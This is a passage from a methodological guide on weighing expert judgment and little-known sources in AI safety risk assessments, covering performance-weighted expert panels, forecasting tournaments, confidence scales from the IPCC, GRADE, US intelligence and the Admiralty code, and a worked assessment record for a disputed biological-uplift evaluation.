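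A cut-off of 0.01 or 0.05 would reduce the famous expert's weight from 1% to zero. Cooke includes a cut-off because the theory behind the model requires one to ensure that experts maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine where to set it. One common choice is the value that gives the combined answer the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. An assessor who reads that a panel of twelve reached some figure should therefore ask how many of the twelve had any weight.

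### Citation weights on seven nuclear panels

In the 1990s, the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a series of panels of internationally known scientists on the consequences of a nuclear accident, such as how far radioactive material would travel and how it would affect health. Seven of the panels had usable seed questions. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang used those questions to compare three sets of weights in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes* (2008). They based each expert's citation weight on how many papers by the other panel members cited that expert, excluding self-citations.

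The table shows the combined score (accuracy × information) of each panel's weighted answer.

| Panel | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.169 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.644 |
| Soil and plants | 0.00000008 | 0.00000007 | 0.0000014 |
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.199 | 0.840 |
| Wet deposition | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.103 |
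| Dry deposition | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.118 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.382 |

Cooke and colleagues counted four of the seven panels as wins for citation weights over equal weights. Their scores also show a fifth, very narrow win on soil and plants, where all three methods failed badly. Performance weights scored highest on every panel, but they had an unfair advantage because the researchers set and tested them on the same questions.

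Citations were of some use, but an organiser could not have known when to trust them. On two panels, the experts' citation ranks agreed well with their performance ranks. On the early health panel, the more-cited experts tended to do worse, and weighting by citations cut accuracy from 0.092 to 0.002. An organiser needs seed questions to find out which kind of panel they have, and those questions make the citations unnecessary.

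Cooke and colleagues also tested the effect of not inviting experts whom no other member cites. The early health panel had one such expert among its seven members. Without that person, accuracy fell from 0.092 to 0.035 for the equally weighted answer and from 0.389 to 0.021 for the performance-weighted answer.

Results on three other panels were mixed. Dropping three uncited experts from the wet deposition panel raised the accuracy of equal weights from 0.003 to 0.050 but lowered the accuracy of performance weights from 0.256 to 0.170. Dropping uncited experts from the dry deposition panel changed neither figure. So uncited members were not generally better than the rest, but an organiser who screens by citations can lose a panel's most useful member without finding out. The risk is probably greater in AI safety, where someone who publishes mainly on forums may have no citations.

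### Do the weights work on new questions?

A fair test has to use questions that played no part in setting the weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the classical model would pass such a test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, recount that Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If each method were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would win at least 9 about one time in five.

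Colson and Cooke then examined 33 newer studies. Performance weights did better in all but one when tested on the same questions used to set them. For a fairer test, they set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

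Winning here means having the higher product of accuracy and information. On accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 on the held-out questions and equal weights averaged 0.54, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights won because they gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are useful for many engineering decisions, but an assessor worried about a rare catastrophe usually loses more from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide.

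Organisers can get much of the benefit without any weights by asking for ranges as well as best guesses. In one US study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with either equal or performance weights. Across all the studies, the typical error of the simple average of middle estimates was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted ones.

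Critics of weighting also suspect that some experts score better only by luck. Cooke and his co-authors call this the random expert hypothesis. If it is true, it should not matter which expert gave which answer, so they shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. In the 58 studies that Cooke later analysed, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in about 76% of its shuffled versions, where luck alone would give 50%. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance is roughly one in a trillion. Cooke estimates that luck could still explain the differences between experts in a fifth to a quarter of the panels.

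The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better across a set of seed questions, but not that they will also be better on the question the panel was set up to answer. The scores are also too noisy to rank good experts. A perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any accuracy score between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, one will therefore get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time.

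A study by Nane and Cooke suggests that a different set of questions could also produce quite different scores. They measured where the true values fell within the distributions that 20 experts gave for 16 questions about ice sheets. The question explained 55% of the variation and the expert only 2%, so the experts tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. This measure understates the differences between experts, though, because an overconfident expert who misses equally often on both sides looks the same as a calibrated one.

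Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, opposed weighting experts by performance. According to Hanea and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, and recommended discussion instead. They also wanted experts to be tested on the target questions, but such tests are rare because people consult experts mainly when the answer won't be known soon.

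Hanea and colleagues think organisers should use both weights and discussion. In their part of the intelligence tournament, they put the previous year's best forecasters into one group without telling them. That group beat the others every year, and applying the classical model's weights within it helped slightly more, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

Most participants became more accurate after discussion, and those who commented and shared sources more often scored better. There was no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The active members may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

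Cooke devised the classical model and co-wrote most of the research that supports it, which is a reason for some caution, but the data are public, so anyone can rerun the tests. On balance, the evidence supports giving less weight to experts who do very badly on relevant seed questions, but gives little reason to weight two experts differently if both do well.

### Testing experts on AI forecasts

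Nuclear engineers can write seed questions from decades of measurements. For AI, the closest thing to a large test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast outcomes for AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the organisers, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among them. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

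The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
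| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences between groups of participants were not statistically significant. Experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both topics, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. An organiser who had set weights in 2022 would have favoured one group or the other depending on which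 topic the seed questions covered.

Cooke and colleagues warn that weighting people by how much probability they gave to what happened rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks an outcome is 60% likely gets the highest expected weight by claiming to be certain of it. This method can also overcount related results. Multiplying the four ratios in the table favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

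Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so weighting participants by accuracy would have barely changed the group's average estimate of catastrophe, while making that average depend on fewer people. Their long-run views may still have differed in quality. Many of the 38 short-run questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, and individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. A high score on such questions may be weak evidence that someone can judge a technology that is changing fast.

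### A panel of prominent experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they recruited 339 experts policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

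Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, with differences that were rarely statistically significant. Individuals still disagreed a great deal, which accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. An assessor therefore can't choose between these forecasters by their field. The main results don't compare more and less prominent experts, and the panel is poorly suited to that comparison because the institute recruited for prominence.

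Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The institute wants to identify the members who were most accurate on such questions and examine their views on other topics. This would, in effect, use the forecasts as seed questions.

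Superforecasters changed their minds faster than the experts did. In 2025 they expected slightly less AI progress than the experts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when an AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups also expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. It reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

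By May and June 2026, the two groups also held similar views about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. An organiser who still gave superforecasters a low weight because of their 2022 AI forecasts would be penalising them for views that many no longer hold.

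A little-known critic also improved the panel's first report, which had misreported a question that asked members to predict how the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030. The blogger titotal, who had found the faults in the AI 2027 model, published a full explanation of the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report, as comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show.

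### Choosing seed questions for an AI safety panel

A seed question should require the same knowledge as the panel's main question. For the opening case, an organiser could ask how many of 40 beginners completed a laboratory procedure in an unpublished trial, what a new model will score on a biology test with refusals left out, or how often a second grader overturned the first grader's marks. Nobody on the panel should already know the answers, so the organiser may have to drop some questions if a member works for the laboratory.

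These questions test knowledge of beginners, models and scoring, but not of how attackers behave. An organiser who cannot find good seed questions about attackers should weight the members equally on that part of the problem. Predicting test scores well is not a reason to give a member more weight when the panel estimates how many people would try to build a weapon.

The questions should also not all depend on the same unexpected event. The chi-square calculation treats them as independent, but twenty forecasts of test scores could all be wrong if one new model is unexpectedly good. To compare studies of different sizes, Cooke keeps each expert's shares in the four bins and lowers *N*. An organiser can use the same method to see how the results change if 20 related questions count as fewer independent ones.

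| Independent questions that the 20 are worth | Famous expert's accuracy | Unknown expert's accuracy | Weights (famous, unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.83 | 1%, 99% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 14%, 86% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 37%, 63% |

The formula for overlapping sources implies that 20 questions with a correlation of only about 0.16 would provide as much information as roughly five independent ones. The unknown expert would still deserve more weight, but the organiser would have little reason to ignore the famous one.

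If seed questions would take too long to resolve, an organiser can score people by how closely their forecasts agree with other people's. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups, and even single forecasters, chosen by this kind of measure could be nearly as accurate as a much larger crowd. The method is a poor choice for a panel that might include a lone dissenter with new evidence, because that person would get a lower score for disagreeing.

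An organiser should also compare the panel's answers to the seed questions with those from an AI forecaster and a simple rule that predicts no change, to see whether the experts add anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. It is less clear whether they do as well on other kinds of question. In a test about a year earlier, AI models did much worse on conditional questions, which are about what would happen if some other event occurred first. Many questions about safeguards are conditional, so testing an AI forecaster on relevant seed questions is as important as testing a person on them.

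The organiser should choose the seed questions and the cut-off before seeing anyone's answers to the main question, then publish both the equally weighted and the performance-weighted results. In the example with the two specialists, these are 16% and 29.7%, both above the 5% threshold for extra safeguards. If the threshold were 20%, the decision would depend on the weights, and the organiser should check whether removing any one or two seed questions would reverse it.

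## Writing down the confidence and the reasons for it

An organiser who publishes both 16% and 29.7% shows readers how much the weights matter, but not what either figure is based on. Someone who finds the figures a year later needs to know which sources went into them, who checked those sources and who disagreed. Climate scientists, doctors and intelligence analysts have standard ways of recording this, and some of these methods make it easier than others for a well-known name to raise the stated confidence.

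### Evidence and agreement at the IPCC

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common scale on which authors rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those ratings without a confidence level.

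These levels are not probabilities. Authors who can estimate a probability may report it separately, as a range or with a fixed term such as "likely", which means 66–100%. Either way, they must write a traceable account in the chapter, describing the evidence and agreement behind the finding. An honest account of the glacier date would have shown that no measurement supported it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a view before the group discusses the finding, since groups tend to converge and become overconfident.

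Reputation can affect the agreement rating, because the guidance does not define whose agreement counts. If authors count the scientists who agree, a famous group with many followers will score well, and a finding few people have read will score badly however good it is. But authors can also write "robust evidence, low agreement", a difference that a single confidence level would hide. That would fairly describe the opening case just after an outside evaluator reran the scoring and found the fault, when the evidence was strong but hardly anyone had heard of it.

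Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different confidence levels for the same pair of ratings. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, argues that authors often rely on expert judgement rather than a process that others could repeat. It recommends basing the ratings on systematic reviews where these exist.

### Expert evidence and expert opinion in medicine

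Writers of medical guidelines use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Some older systems included expert opinion as the lowest grade of evidence. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that expert opinion is not evidence, although experts often have evidence to give. A surgeon who reports operating on 100 prostate cancer patients, none of whom died of the disease, is giving evidence. If the surgeon says only that the operation works, nobody can judge that opinion without knowing what it is based on.

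For a guideline on a rare clotting disorder, the organisers had little research to use, so they gave experts a form that asked how many patients each had seen and how large the effect of each treatment had been. They then combined the answers and appraised them like a series of case reports. They rated the certainty as very low because of imprecision and the risk of bias, but the panel at least had something it could inspect. Fame also matters little with such a form, because a little-known doctor who has treated thirty patients adds more to the total than a famous one who has treated five.

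Schünemann and colleagues want panels to agree in advance on when members may introduce new evidence. Otherwise a persuasive expert can sway a meeting with evidence nobody has had time to check. They expect their approach to reduce the weight panels give experts' evidence, though they had tried the forms in only a few guidelines.

Many guideline writers are much less careful. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean* examined 69 guidelines that used the term "expert opinion". Of their 2,390 recommendations, 907 carried that label, and in 91% of cases the writers did not explain why.

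An AI safety panel could use the same kind of form. If a laboratory's engineer says the model is hopeless at guiding bench work, the organiser can ask how many sessions the engineer watched, with which version of the model, and how many succeeded. The analyst in the opening case has not watched any sessions. In a GRADE-style assessment, the complaint about refusals would be a reason to rate the laboratory's test lower for risk of bias. How much lower would depend on what the laboratory did with the refusals, not on who noticed the problem.

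### Probability and confidence in US intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets their standards for written analysis in a directive called ICD 203. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts explain how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* notes that the directive was revised again in June 2023.

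The 2015 directive fixes the meaning of each likelihood term, but the meanings differ from the IPCC's.

| Probability | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

An assessor who writes "likely" should therefore give the number too.

Separating confidence from probability makes sense in principle. An assessor might give 50% both to heads on a fair coin and to an untested claim about a model. No research will change the estimate for the coin before the toss, but one good test could change the estimate for the claim a great deal.

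The agencies have struggled to apply this idea. In a critique that dates from about 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that most agencies used the levels high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria for each. Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" by default. As an example of a pairing that makes no sense, the critique describes an analyst who is almost certain that one country will invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is that weak, the analyst has no basis for being almost certain.

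All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources when they set a confidence level. In 2013 a senior official said analytic confidence mainly reflected how far analysts trusted their sources. Reputation can therefore directly affect the rating, because a thin argument from trusted sources can be rated "high confidence".

An assessor can state how far the probability would move after the next practical check instead of using the undefined word. In the scoring case, confidence was 65% before the rerun, which would have moved it to 51% or 74% depending on the result.

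Other parts of the directive are more useful for weighing an unknown source. ODNI asks analysts to describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, motives, possible bias and expertise, but does not list fame. Analysts should also consider other explanations, state their most important assumptions, and identify what would change their judgement. If two agencies disagree significantly, they should tell their readers. In the opening case, an analyst following these rules would note that the laboratory has the transcripts and a commercial interest, while its critic has no transcripts and something to gain from finding a fault.

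### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
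| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

NATO's 2003 definitions, which Dragos posted on a working group's forum, require officers to rate the source's reliability with a letter and the report's credibility with a number, and to judge the two independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is rated B2.

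The letter depends on a source's past reports, not on how well known it is. Under the 2003 definitions, F is for a source that the service has not used before. According to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), F also covers a source who has not previously supplied relevant information. A famous physicist who comments on a biology test for the first time should therefore get the same F as the unknown analyst. A hurried reader may still mistake F for the worst grade, because it comes after E.

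The number can be unfair to newcomers. An officer grades content as doubtful if it tends to conflict with earlier reports and as improbable if it contradicts them, however well argued it is. In AI safety the developer usually reports first, so the analyst's complaint would probably start as an F5. If an outside evaluator then reran the scoring and found the same fault, the complaint would become an F1, and the officer could accept it without deciding whether the analyst was reliable.

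### Whether officers keep the two grades apart

The code works as intended only if officers judge the two grades separately. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of the ratings had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Matching grades aren't necessarily mistakes, since reliable sources tend to send true reports. But when officers give so many reports the same grade, the code does little to tell those reports apart.

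Samet then tested 37 army captains who were about to finish an intelligence course. They saw 100 pairs of reports with different ratings and chose the report in each pair that they thought was more likely to be true. They also estimated how often a report with a given letter would carry a given number, and assigned probabilities to the grades. They repeated these tasks two weeks later.

About a quarter of the captains treated the letter and the number as independent, while the rest treated them as closely linked. When they judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter, which should help an unknown source whose information has been rated credible. Each captain was fairly consistent, but different captains attached very different probabilities to the same grade. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 people who attended both sessions because their answers were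 incoherent, so the results may overstate how consistent officers are.

Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability based on everything known, including the source's measured record. That would remove the ambiguity of the letters, but readers could no longer tell how much of the figure came from the source's record and how much from the content.

In an appendix to *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), Paul Kantor notes that it was unclear whether people who share warnings about cyberattacks have already allowed for the source's reliability when they state their confidence. If they have, a recipient who makes the same allowance counts the source's reputation twice. Kantor also proposes labelling each report as either a new event or a further report of a known one, so that recipients don't mistake repetition for confirmation.

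Merging reports can also hide a disagreement. In one of Kantor's examples, two highly reliable sources disagree about how likely a threat is. Multiplying the odds from their reports leaves no support for either source's answer and only 3% for a compromise that neither favoured. An assessor who gets such a result should keep both reports and find out why they conflict.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

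The *International AI Safety Report* has many writers, so no one person's reputation could settle a dispute. Outside specialists review early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then review a combined draft. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they think appropriate, with full discretion over the content.

The UK government's summary of procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) states that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The writers should try to reach consensus, but they can note dissenting views if differences remain. Recording why people disagree is especially useful for a little-known dissenter, because readers can then judge the reason instead of counting supporters.

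The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) aims to summarise "scientific literature". A writer who took that phrase narrowly could leave out a forum post even if its argument was correct. Neither this summary nor the report's outline of its process gives a rule for choosing between a well-known source and a strong but little-cited one.

Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that reviewed the 2026 report. Their informal reviewers include critics such as Luca Righetti, whose forum post had questioned OpenAI's weapons tests. The list doesn't show whose comments changed the text.

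The executive summary sometimes describes uncertainty without quantifying it. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Those possibilities cover almost every outcome, so a reader can't tell which one the writers expect. The report does include some forecasts with figures, which readers can dispute more easily and later score for accuracy.

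### Confidence in a safety case

Touzet and colleagues want developers to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is in a risk model, then use the results in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They point out that safety cases do not aim to produce these estimates themselves.

METR used words to judge Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 separately from its conclusion, but a reviewer can also use numbers. Suppose a safety case has ten steps, all of which must hold, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the steps fail independently, the chance that they all hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It could be as low as 50% if no two steps can fail together, or as high as 95% if the steps can only fail all at once, through a shared mistake.

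If the reviewer would give the conclusion a 50% chance even if the argument failed, confidence in the conclusion is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80.

Suppose a little-known critic objects to one step, and the reviewer's confidence in that step falls from 95% to 60%. The chance that the whole argument holds drops from 60% to 38%, and confidence in the conclusion from 80% to 69%. If the reviewer had written only that the case was "adequate", nobody could have seen how much the objection mattered.

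### A record an assessor can fill in

None of the four older standards has a rule for a strong argument that few people have cited. Authors can describe one using the IPCC scale, and the Admiralty code lets confirmation make up for an unknown source, but the assessor still has to decide how much the argument should count. The record below shows that decision. Its right-hand column covers the scoring case after an outside evaluator has confirmed the fault but before anyone has compared the model with the specialists on the same questions.

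| Entry | Scoring case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The laboratory's model, as released, cannot guide an untrained person through the bench work needed to make a biological weapon. |
| Sources traced | The laboratory's system card, based on its own test. The analyst's post, based on the laboratory's published averages. Two news stories that only repeat the system card. All four rest on one test. |
| What was checked, and by whom | An outside evaluator reran the scoring from the saved answers and found that the laboratory had counted refusals as failures. Nobody has tested the model again or checked the claim that it beat the specialists. |
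| Confidence without the little-known source | 75%, up from 50% before the laboratory's report. |
| Confidence with it | 51%. The figure stays between 50% and 54% whether the assessor first gave the analyst a 90% or a 10% chance of being right. |
| Dissent kept | One assessor says about 33%, because the laboratory may have chosen this scoring method to hide an alarming result. |
| What would change the judgement | The specialists' scores on the questions the model answered. If the model did better, confidence falls to about 15%. If it did clearly worse, confidence rises to about 76%. |

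The 76% figure is based on the assumption that such a result would be three times as likely if the model lacked the capability as if it had it. The assessor should write down that assumption before seeing the scores, since it is easy to decide afterwards that an unwelcome result was not very informative.

The figure without the little-known source, 75%, leaves out the analyst's post and everything that followed from it, including the rerun. The gap between 75% and 51% is therefore how much the post changed the assessor's confidence. The assessor should write down the 75% before reading the post, because an earlier opinion is hard to reconstruct honestly.

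A record should also include a date and the previous figure, so that readers can see what caused any change. If later research settles the claim, the assessor can score both figures. Over several cases, the scores would show whether reading little-known sources had made the assessor more accurate. The analyst would also have the start of a track record, and would no longer be rated F when their next post appears.

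### Signs of a bad entry

A colleague who knows little about the subject can still spot many bad entries:

- Confidence is high, the only reason is that a leading laboratory or researcher made the claim, and the entry for checks is empty.
- A novel claim from an unknown author has moved the figure a long way, and the assessor's only comment is that the post was clear and well written.
- The list of sources is long, but every one of them leads back to the same system card.
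- The figures with and without the little-known source are identical, and the assessor has not written which step of its argument fails.
- The dissent entry reads "one reviewer disagreed" and gives no reason.
- The assessor has written "unlikely" or "moderate confidence" without a number.
- A refuted report has pushed confidence below where it stood before the report came out, and the record lists no separate evidence against the claim.
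- Nothing under "what would change the judgement" could happen before the decision.

If the confidence figure in an entry seems to depend on a source's name, a colleague can hide the names, leave each source's access and interests visible, and try to work out the figure from the rest of the record. If the colleague's figure is far from the assessor's, the assessor should explain the difference or change the original figure.
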